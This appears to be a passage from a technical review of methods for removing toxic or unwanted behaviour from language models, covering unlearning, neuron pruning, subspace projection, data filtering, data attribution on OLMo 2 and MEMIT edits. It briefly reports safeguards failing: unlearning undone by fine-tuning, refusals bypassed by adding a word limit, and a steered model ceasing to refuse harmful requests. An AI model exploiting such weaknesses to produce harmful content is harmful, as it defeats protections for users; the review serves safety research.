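The weight is 1 at the start, when P equals P₀, and shrinks as P falls. The table shows how quickly it shrinks for two values of β. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses the higher value, 0.9.

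| P as a share of P₀ | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.004 |

At β = 0.1, NPO still behaves much like gradient ascent, and the two have the same gradient in the limit as β approaches 0.

The NPO loss can't fall below zero, but it would reach zero only at P = 0, which the softmax function never produces, so the weights keep drifting, though ever more slowly. For a simple two-class classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. Each tenfold increase in steps, such as from 1,000 to 10,000, multiplies the distance by ten under gradient ascent but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO.

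They tested both methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, made it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compared the result with a model trained only on the others. They count forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test comparing the two models gives a p-value above 0.05, which means the test did not detect a difference between them.

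In the 1% task, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth gradient step, then deteriorated sharply. Anyone using it therefore has to stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop. Only variants of NPO passed the threshold in the 5% task, and in the 10% task only NPO with an extra loss on the retain set passed it while keeping most of the model's general performance.

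Surprisingly, increasing the weight of the extra loss on the retain set from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general performance, although a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. Their model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors and correct ones elsewhere. Models trained to answer "I don't know" also gave that reply to common-sense questions, the same leak that Wang and colleagues saw in their edited models.

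These results favour deletion, but they come from tests on biographies of invented authors, where a fluent wrong answer counts as success because a model that had never been trained on the author's biography would also guess. After a toxic prompt, a fluent continuation could still be an insult, so the results are better evidence that NPO is stable than that it reduces toxicity.

### How far each change moves the probabilities

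Suppose that, after some prompt, the model gives a toxic word a probability of 0.6, a harmless word A 0.3, another harmless word B 0.099, and "Sorry" 0.001. Deletion cuts the toxic word's probability to 0.06 and scales up the others in proportion. One kind of replacement raises A to 0.9, and the other raises "Sorry" to 0.9 as the start of a canned response. Both replacements scale down the remaining probabilities in proportion.

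| Next word | Original | Deletion | Edit to A | Edit to "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic word | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.705 | 0.9 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.233 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| "Sorry" | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| KL(original ‖ changed), in nats | 0 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 2.29 |

For deletion, the three harmless words keep their proportions, so they count as one block that grows from 0.4 to 0.94:

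0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.06) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.94) = 1.38 − 0.34 = 1.04

The canned response changes the model's predictions more than twice as much as either alternative, because it takes probability from A and B as well as from the toxic word and gives it to a word that the model almost never used here. The gap is wider if the changed model comes first in the KL divergence, which is then 0.66 for deletion, 0.79 for A and 5.89 for "Sorry". A bigger change on the target prompt probably needs a bigger change to the weights, with more risk to other prompts.

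Replacing the toxic word with a plausible alternative changes the model's probabilities about as much as deletion does. The edit to A produces a slightly smaller change only because it leaves the toxic word at 0.086. Proportional deletion to that level would have produced a change of 0.84. Scaling the other words in proportion is the smallest change, measured this way, that brings the toxic word down to a given probability. Real deletion methods change weights rather than editing probabilities directly, and will seldom keep the proportions intact, so 1.04 is the smallest possible change for a cut to 0.06.

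The example also shows that perplexity on toxic text can rise because removal worked. All three changes make the toxic word much less likely, so they must raise the perplexity of any text that contains it after this prompt. If one token in a 20-token text becomes ten times less likely and the rest stay the same, perplexity rises by about 12% (a factor of 10^(1/20)). To find damage, a researcher has to measure perplexity on text that the model should still be able to write.

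### Removing neurons

All of these methods need a list of prompts and unwanted outputs to suppress. A developer could instead remove whatever part of the model produces toxic text in general, if she can separate it from the part needed to produce any text. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this on LLaMA-7B in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*. They trained one small add-on module on ordinary instructions and others on toxic or untruthful ones, then subtracted a bad module from the ordinary one. With plain subtraction, the text became more repetitive as the subtracted module was given more weight, because that module also holds some of the ability to write fluently.

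To fix this, they compared the two modules row by row, set aside the component the modules shared, and subtracted only the remainder. In the toxicity experiments, they discarded settings that produced very repetitive output and chose the best of the rest. The best weight for plain subtraction was 0.4 on one instruction dataset and 0.2 on another. Setting aside the shared component raised these weights to 2.0 and 1.4, so the developer could subtract much more before the text broke down.

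Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, deal with the same overlap by comparing how active each neuron is on two datasets. Their method, selective pruning, gives every neuron a score:

score = average activity on the forget set / (average activity on the retain set + ε)

Activity is the absolute value of the neuron's output, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.8 on toxic comments and 0.2 on ordinary text scores 4, while one that averages 2.0 and 1.9 scores only about 1, although it is more active on toxic comments than the first neuron. The method sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. In most of the experiments, it recalculates the scores after each round because other neurons can take over the task of the removed ones.

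For toxicity, Pochinkov and Schoots used news comments with toxicity labels. In GPT-2 Large, they removed attention neurons in steps of 0.5% until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, from 18.0 to 18.5. They removed 6.5% of the attention neurons in total, and the share of toxic comments in the model's output fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. In Llama 2 7B, they removed 0.5% of the attention neurons and 0.5% of the MLP neurons. The toxic share fell from 1.5% to zero, perplexity rose from 7.90 to 7.94, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

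These side effects are small, but the models already produced little toxic text. A fall from 1.5% to zero means 15 fewer toxic comments in a sample of 1,000. Das and colleagues' prompts would be a much harder test. Pochinkov and Schoots also point out that the method works only if a dataset captures the unwanted behaviour neatly. They suspect that pruning removes a behaviour that other methods only hide, but they did not check how much retraining would bring it back.

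### Projecting out a toxic subspace

Pruning deletes individual neurons, although Geva and colleagues had found that a layer's prediction rarely matches that of any one of its neurons. A more flexible unit is a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers in a hidden state. A set of directions spans a subspace. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which finds a few directions associated with toxicity and stops the MLPs from adding to the hidden state along them.

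Uppaal and colleagues used an existing dataset that pairs sentences from Wikipedia with toxic counterparts generated by a steered language model. They ran the target model on both sentences in each pair and carried out three steps in each layer they edited.

1. They subtracted each non-toxic sentence's internal vector from that of its toxic partner and stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix. From every row they then removed the component that lies along μ, the average vector of the non-toxic sentences.
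2. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the rows' length, in descending order. They kept the first k as the columns of a matrix V, with k = 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for larger models.
3. They formed the projector P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and replaced the MLP's output matrix W with PW. (P is a matrix here, not a probability.)

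If the toxic direction is the first of two axes, an MLP that would have added the vector (3, 4) to the hidden state adds (0, 4) after the edit. The edit changes the matrix itself, so it applies to every prompt, including those that nobody thought to list, and requires no extra computation when the model runs. Attention modules and unedited layers can still add to the hidden state along the toxic direction, so the edit weakens the toxic signal but may not remove it.

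Uppaal and colleagues checked what they were deleting by finding the words that each direction makes more likely. In layer 14 of GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded to obscenities and words such as "damn" and "stupid". The third and fourth corresponded to topics, with words like "disclaimer" and "globalization". The average vector μ corresponded to commas, "and" and "the". Deleting too many directions would therefore remove topics from the model, and failing to exclude μ from the deletion would remove basic grammar.

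Uppaal and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on prompts from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| GPT-2 medium | Sentence pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 48.0% | 29.70 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.86 |
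| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.50 |
| ProFS without removing μ | 500 | 9.9% | 94.89 |

ProFS reduced toxicity by about 21 points and DPO by about 12, and ProFS used a quarter as much data. ProFS also raised perplexity by 9%, while DPO raised it by less than 1%. Uppaal and colleagues regard the 9% increase as insignificant, but each method did better on one of the two measures, so ranking them would require a comparison at equal perplexity. The model in the last row has by far the lowest toxicity, but it is broken. Its continuations were mostly nonsense, such as one about a fox that turns into an "urchin" with an invented Latin name.

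ProFS had little effect on the average score over seven standard tests for four larger models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. The biggest drop was from 64.2 to 63.6, for Mistral 7B.

ProFS also tolerates mislabelled data unusually well. Reversing half of the labels hardly changed its results, while DPO got worse. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic sentences in a pair turns its difference vector t into −t, but the decomposition depends only on products of the form t tᵀ, which stay the same. For the same reason, however, the decomposition finds the line along which the sentences in each pair differ but not which end is toxic. The projector therefore removes movement along that line in both directions, including any that the model uses for something harmless.

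Uppaal and colleagues call ProFS model editing, which is accurate in the sense that it changes weights directly. However, it has no target text and does not make any chosen reply more likely, so under the distinction between target and means it is deletion in the weights, like the reversed MEMIT objective. The two methods act on different layers. ProFS edits GPT-2 medium from layer 11 of 24 upwards, because changing the upper layers did less damage to ordinary text, while causal tracing on GPT-2 XL pointed to the first six layers.

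### How deletion without training stands in 2026

*Projecting Out the Malice* presents two objections to earlier deletions of this kind. The first is that when a method removes individual toxic vectors, combinations of the remaining vectors can rebuild them. If a developer deletes (1, 0) but leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1), subtracting (0, 1) from (1, 1) gives (1, 0) again. ProFS avoids this within each matrix it edits, since no combination of the projected outputs has a component along the deleted directions. The second objection, which does apply to ProFS, is that the subspace found separately for each layer contains noise when the number of sentence pairs is limited. The paper proposes GLOSS, which identifies and removes one toxic subspace for the whole model.

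Independent evidence on such edits is scarce. In April 2026, Si, Li and colleagues surveyed 27 papers on methods that change a model's behaviour without gradient-based training, in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. ProFS was the only method that edits weights. They note its main practical advantage, that the developer makes the edit once and the model runs as fast as before. They left it out of their own experiments because they considered filtering toxic content outside their focus on safety.

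The experiments covered prompts, changes to hidden states and changes to sampling, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. No method improved safety, truthfulness and bias together, nor did any of the eight combinations. Methods that act on hidden states were especially sensitive to their settings.

The method most similar to ProFS in these experiments is Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which projects hidden states as the model runs instead of changing the weights. SEA's version for truthfulness lowered the scores of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by 0.05 to 0.34 points on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers on a ten-point scale. On Llama 3.1 70B, with nearly the same settings, the score fell from 8.95 to 1.00, and the model no longer refused any harmful requests. Projecting weights may be more robust than projecting hidden states, but Uppaal and colleagues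 tested ProFS only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. A developer who wants to use it on a larger model would have to choose the layers and the number of directions again, and test ordinary abilities as carefully as toxicity.

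## The case for deleting the training data

Editing a trained model's weights requires finding where a behaviour is stored and working out what else each change will affect. Data deletion avoids both problems because the model never learns the behaviour. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. They point out that users get round trained refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and that a few steps of further training undo current unlearning methods.

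Retraining without the forget set also meets Yoon and colleagues' strict standard for unlearning by definition, while every other method is an attempt to imitate the result. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to filtering, but they still treat a model trained on perfectly filtered data as the ideal and do not expect to beat it.

However, a model may meet this standard and still show the unwanted behaviour, because the standard concerns only the data. For example, a model that has never seen a particular set of insults may still learn to produce insults from the novels and news reports that remain. The case for data deletion therefore depends on how well developers can identify the examples that teach a behaviour. They can search for these examples by content before pretraining, or wait until the behaviour appears and trace it back to them.

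### Filtering before pretraining

A pretraining filter usually takes four steps:

1. People or a strong language model label a sample of documents as wanted or unwanted.
2. The developer trains a small classifier on those labels, because running a large model over the whole corpus would cost too much.
3. She chooses a threshold for the classifier's score.
4. She discards every document above the threshold and trains the model on the rest.

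The threshold sets the balance between two kinds of error. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that really were unwanted. If the corpus contains T unwanted documents,

documents removed = recall · T / precision

Shilov and colleagues report that a filter for hazardous biology, built by O'Brien and colleagues, had a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%. In GPT-2's training corpus, about 340,000 of the 8 million documents (4.2%) score as toxic. A toxicity filter with the same precision and recall would remove about 757,000 documents, or 9.5% of the corpus. About 333,000 of these would be toxic and 424,000 harmless, and about 6,800 toxic documents would remain. A higher threshold would keep more of the harmless documents but also more of the toxic ones.

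### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Even a perfect classifier would discard useful text if it could only keep or remove whole documents. One web page in Rathi and Radford's sample is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter meant to remove medicine must either keep that sentence or discard the text about farming too. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medical knowledge was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that their models were too small to learn.

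They first needed labels for individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to find 600 features that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one of them. The second rule picks up whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels on the full corpus.

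A developer can use such labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. With removal, the developer also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model cannot learn from them as context either. Removal keeps out more of the unwanted content but breaks up sentences that loss masking would leave intact.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed the prediction of biology text less than document filtering did when both made medical text equally hard to predict. The gap was wider for the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, such a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close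 to chance, so the difference in practical ability is probably smaller than these ratios suggest.

Toxicity may be harder to filter with a token classifier than medical content. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, but an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words, so the classifier would have to recognise the whole phrase.

### Selective gradient masking

Filters are sensitive to labelling errors. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Shilov and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could matter more as models grow. They propose selective gradient masking (SGTM), which leaves the unwanted data in the corpus but controls which weights learn from it.

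Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted content. In the larger of the two experiments, that part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then treats each document according to its label.

| Label | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
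| Uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This step deletes from the weights, as selective pruning does, but selective pruning requires a search for the right neurons, and here the developer assigned them in advance.

The method tolerates labelling errors because the reserved weights specialise. Once they have learned from the labelled examples, unlabelled examples of the same kind also change them more than harmless text does. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights.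 When a filter is used instead, all the text it misses goes into ordinary training.

In the larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each loss of ability as a compute penalty, where 95% means that an unfiltered model would need only 5% of the computing power to do equally well.

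| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The penalties are negative because the filtered models received the same amount of training on less varied text, and so saw more of the other topics. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and harmed performance in related sciences less than the strict filter did, but slightly reduced performance on everything else. The removal also held up fairly well when the researchers retrained the models on biology. The SGTM model needed 350 steps to return to the unfiltered model's level, the same as the strictly filtered model, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the hidden states for unwanted text.

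These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured only how well the models predict text. SGTM also requires the developer to choose the unwanted category before training starts.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Developers often discover a fault only after training. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, describe how to work back from the fault to the data. The developer collects a target set of bad outputs, or of training examples already known to be bad, and estimates how much each training example z contributed to them:

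influence(z) = η · cos(gradient on the target set, gradient on z)

Here η is the average learning rate, and each gradient gives the change in the weights that would make that text more likely. The cosine is close to 1 when training on z pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the bad outputs. The developer ranks all examples by influence, removes the highest-ranked, retrains the model on the rest and checks whether the fault is gone.

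Long outputs make it harder to trace harmful behaviour to training examples, because most of the words in a harmful answer are harmless and obscure the signal from the few that matter. Pan and colleagues therefore used a classifier to flag fewer than 200 candidates in the training data, checked them by hand and used the confirmed ones as the target set. In one test, they hid 97 unsafe examples among more than 41,000 others. They report that models retrained without the top-ranked examples were safer.

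Methods of measuring influence differ greatly in how well they find harmful training examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares examples by the model's hidden states, and by how those states would have to change to produce the reply, instead of by gradients on the weights. For a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on data with planted harmful examples, 99.6% of this method's top 100 examples were planted, compared with 42.5% for LESS, the best method based on weight gradients. But planted examples come from a different source than the data around them, so they may be easier to find than accidental faults.

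### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced an accidental fault in OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute fine-tuned the model on example replies, then trained it with DPO on 378,341 pairs of replies. To build the pairs, it sampled replies from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. It marked the best reply as accepted and a random one of the others as rejected.

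Xiao and Aranguri looked for changes in the model's behaviour without knowing in advance what they would find. They measured how DPO had changed its replies to sampled user prompts, compared those changes with the direction in which each sampled preference pair pushed the model, and grouped similar results. Some groups were innocuous, such as more bold headings and longer answers to "hello". In another, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests that included a harmless instruction about form. For example, it sometimes complied when asked to say something harmful to one's parents in "no more than 50 words", but still refused the same request without the word limit. Across 120 such prompts with 100 replies each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 7.63% of the time, up from close to zero before DPO.

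To find the responsible pairs, the researchers computed two kinds of vector. In both, a(prompt, reply) is the hidden state at layer 20 of the model before DPO, averaged over the tokens of the reply:

behaviour vector = a(prompt, harmful reply) − a(prompt, harmless reply)

pair vector = a(prompt, accepted reply) − a(prompt, rejected reply)

They averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts that showed the fault, then ranked all pairs by the cosine between each pair's vector and this average. As a check, they added the average vector to the pre-DPO model's hidden states, which raised its rate of harmful replies on these prompts from 0% to 29%.

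In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted reply typically complied with a request that the rejected reply refused. In one pair, the user asked for a mock-medieval insult. GPT-4o had graded many such compliant replies as better than refusals, and DPO trained the model to prefer them.

Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the DPO training after either removing the top-ranked pairs or switching their labels, so that the refusal became the accepted reply. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies for their ranking and three others: a random ranking, one based on weight gradients (LESS), and one by a language model that judged the toxicity of the replies.

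| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Weight gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

With the hidden-state ranking, removing 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful replies by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs should do little, so the range of those results, from 6.67% to 8.18%, gives a sense of the noise. The published error margins cover differences between prompts but not between training runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

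### Removing examples or switching their labels

Switching labels is replacement applied to data, because the developer specifies which reply the model should prefer. The OLMo 2 study therefore also compares replacement with deletion, as do Das and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL. Its advantage is that both versions start from the same examples.

| Training data for DPO | Harmful replies | GSM8K (maths) | IFEval (following instructions) | Refusals of safe prompts |
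|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 7.63% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 2.86% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 labels switched | 1.66% | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |

Replacement gave the lower rate of harmful replies, but it lowered the mathematics score by about four points and made the model more likely to refuse safe requests. Most of this damage does not depend on which pairs the researchers chose, since switching 30,000 random labels lowered the mathematics score to 68.5% and raised refusals of safe prompts to 10.8%. Random switching also reduced harmful replies to 4.96%, achieving almost half the reduction of the best ranking. Reversing 8% of the labels probably weakens everything the model learns from DPO, both good and bad.

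When fewer pairs are changed, whether removing or switching them works better depends on how they are ranked. When the researchers ranked pairs by hidden states, removing 12,000 of them worked much better than switching them. When they ranked by weight gradients, switching 12,000 was slightly better and left 2.57% harmful replies, with a mathematics score of 70.7%. The study doesn't establish that switching is better in general, but it suggests that removing is safer when a developer is unsure which labels are wrong, because removing a good example only wastes it, while switching it teaches the model the opposite.

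Removing whole sources reduced harmful replies the most. Xiao and Aranguri counted how many of each source model's accepted replies ranked among the 3,000 most suspicious. The best ranking for this test scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour vectors instead of by their average. It identified GPT-4o, Gemma-2-27B and two InternLM models. Removing every pair that contained a reply from any of these four models cut harmful replies by 85%, to 1.17%, and the mathematics score was 74.2%.

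This deletion is much larger than the others. The four models supplied about 92,600 accepted replies, nearly a quarter of the total, and only 1.1% to 1.4% of each model's accepted replies were among the top 3,000. The result is still useful in practice, because a developer can drop a source without judging each example.

Going back to the model before DPO would also have removed the fault, but that model scored only 53.8% in mathematics and refused 14.4% of safe prompts. By tracing the fault, the researchers could keep most of what the model had learned from DPO.

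### Does a model need to have seen toxic text?

A common objection to pretraining filters is that a model has to know what toxic text looks like to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by pretraining versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Every mixture contained the same amount of C4, a collection of filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in amounts that made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, and trained each version twice.

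Their explanation for why toxic data might help rests on entanglement. If a model represents features as directions in its hidden states, the entanglement of feature i is

E(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing a hidden state one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech. In a toy model with more features than dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers could also tell toxic from harmless text slightly more accurately from the hidden states of the model trained with 25% 4chan data.

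They then tried to detoxify the models by prompting them, steering the outputs of their attention heads, and applying standard fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows the toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, that Perspective gave the models' replies to two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. The ToxiGen prompts are about 13 demographic groups. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity on ordinary web text, so lower is better.

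| Treatment | Pretraining data | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | Clean | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | Clean | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
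| DPO | Clean | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% 4chan | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic, as advocates of filtering would expect. After treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model. The DPO results are the best evidence, because the score on RealToxicityPrompts fell to less than half of the clean model's while the loss hardly differed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning brought a much smaller benefit, from 28.0 to 25.8.

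Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest toxicity but raised its loss by 0.61, an 84% rise in perplexity, so the steering results should be compared at equal loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model resulted in almost the same loss. At that loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The advantage of toxic pretraining thus depends on the prompts and on how strongly the developer steers.

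The study also weakens the simplest argument for data deletion. The clean model still scored 31.2 on RealToxicityPrompts, although its training data contained very little toxic text. Filtering reduced the model's toxicity but left a good deal to remove afterwards.

Li and colleagues tested only one small model and one extreme source of toxic text, and they advise developers to find the best proportion of such text by experiment. In their tests, steering became less effective once 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. A developer who publishes a model's weights without applying steering also has reason to prefer a model trained on clean data, because other people may never apply the steering themselves.

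The objection seems weaker for knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This shortcut wouldn't work for toxicity, because even a model trained on filtered text has seen most of the words used in insults.

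The objection applies more to pretraining than to later stages. Toxic text in pretraining can help a model recognise toxicity, but the OLMo 2 pairs rewarded the model for producing harmful replies. A developer could reasonably keep some toxic text in pretraining and still delete such pairs from the post-training data.

### The cost of training again

Retraining is the main practical obstacle to deleting data. Each of Li and colleagues' pretraining runs took less than 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At Xiao and Aranguri's assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, each run cost less than $480. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 41,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, which would cost nearly $20 million if the chips worked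 equally efficiently. Even with 16,000 chips, pretraining would take about three weeks, whereas a large batch of MEMIT edits takes hours. The developer would then have to repeat all later training, and users would still have the faulty model in the meantime.

Filtering before pretraining avoids the expense of retraining, but only for behaviour that the developer foresaw. Faults from post-training are cheaper to correct because the developer can restart from the model saved before that stage. Ranking all 378,341 OLMo 2 preference pairs by hidden states cost Xiao and Aranguri about $30 in H100 time, compared with $320 for weight gradients and $500 for the toxicity judge. However, they examined only one behaviour in depth because testing each ranking required a full new DPO run.

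To remove a behaviour by deleting training data, the developer also needs the original data and the saved model. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive open model family whose makers publish both. People who have only downloaded a model's weights cannot delete its training data, so if a fault is found after release, they can only change the weights or add safeguards around the model.

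## Editing and deletion compared on toxic text, and the effect of layer choice

The arguments for replacement and for deletion in the weights mostly rest on separate experiments, with different models, prompts and measures. Das and colleagues tried both on GPT-2 XL, using the same algorithm (MEMIT) and prompts from the same set. They also varied which layers MEMIT changed, and this affected the results at least as much as the choice between replacement and deletion.

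### Twelve ways to edit

The roughly 1,298 prompts look harmless, but 62.86% of the unmodified model's continuations were toxic. Its perplexity on the prompts was 78.19. Causal tracing pointed to the first six of the model's 48 layers. Das and colleagues compared editing these layers with editing random layers from the whole network and random layers from the first 15. In each case they edited either one layer or several, with either the first word of a non-toxic reply or a canned response as the target.

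| Layers changed | First word: perplexity | First word: toxic | Canned response: perplexity | Canned response: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random | 90.33 | 58.17% | 88.13 | 47.53% |
| Several random | 129 | 45.78% | 106.06 | 28.61% |
| One random early | 90.19 | 58.12% | 91.85 | 54.10% |
| Several random early | 133 | 57.73% | 133 | 37.37% |
| One traced | 86.25 | 59.23% | 88.63 | 56.24% |
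| Several traced | 98.88 | 57.40% | 105.63 | 53.42% |

Every edit reduced toxicity and raised perplexity. Editing several random layers to produce a canned response cut the toxic share by more than half, to 28.61%. The same edit in the traced layers lowered it only to 53.42%, with nearly the same perplexity. On these two measures alone, a developer would have no reason to trace layers.

Editing the traced layers left the text more coherent than editing random layers or random early layers. Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of about ten continuations for each of 100 prompts. The edit scored 3.29 in the traced layers, 3.19 in random early layers and 2.73 in random layers. One prompt was about internet rage "over Kick-". With random layers edited, the model kept repeating the words "provocative prompts". With random early layers edited, it repeated itself about not being able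 to take a joke. With the traced layers edited, it wrote a fluent news item about a crowdfunded video game.

Perplexity didn't reflect this difference because Das and colleagues measured it on the prompts, which people wrote, and not on the model's own continuations. A model can therefore predict the prompts fairly well and still get stuck repeating a phrase when it generates text. This repetition can earn a good toxicity score, since a phrase like "provocative prompts" is inoffensive however often the model repeats it.

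The higher coherence in the traced layers may also arise because the edit changed very little in many cases. More than half of the continuations from these layers were still toxic, and the news item contains no refusal, although the canned response was supposed to produce one. Das and colleagues give no coherence score for the unmodified model, so it is unclear how much of the 3.29 comes from good editing rather than weak editing.

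Edits to early layers may be weaker because the change passes through more later layers, where other computations could dilute it. MEMIT computes its target vector at the last layer it changes. If each multi-layer edit changed six layers, the last one would on average be about layer 42 for random layers and layer 14 for random early layers, compared with layer 6 for the traced layers. The toxic share after the canned-response edits rises in the same order, from 28.61% to 37.37% to 53.42%. The first-word edits fit this explanation less well, because random early and traced layers gave almost the same result. Still, the table can't separate the effect of tracing from the effect of depth.

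Chance could also have affected the results. Das and colleagues average the results for one random layer over five runs, but don't report doing so for the results with several random layers. If each of those figures comes from a single draw of layers, another draw could give quite a different figure. The random early layers also overlap with the traced ones, since any layer drawn from the first 15 has a 40% chance of being among the first six.

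### Whether canned responses do more damage

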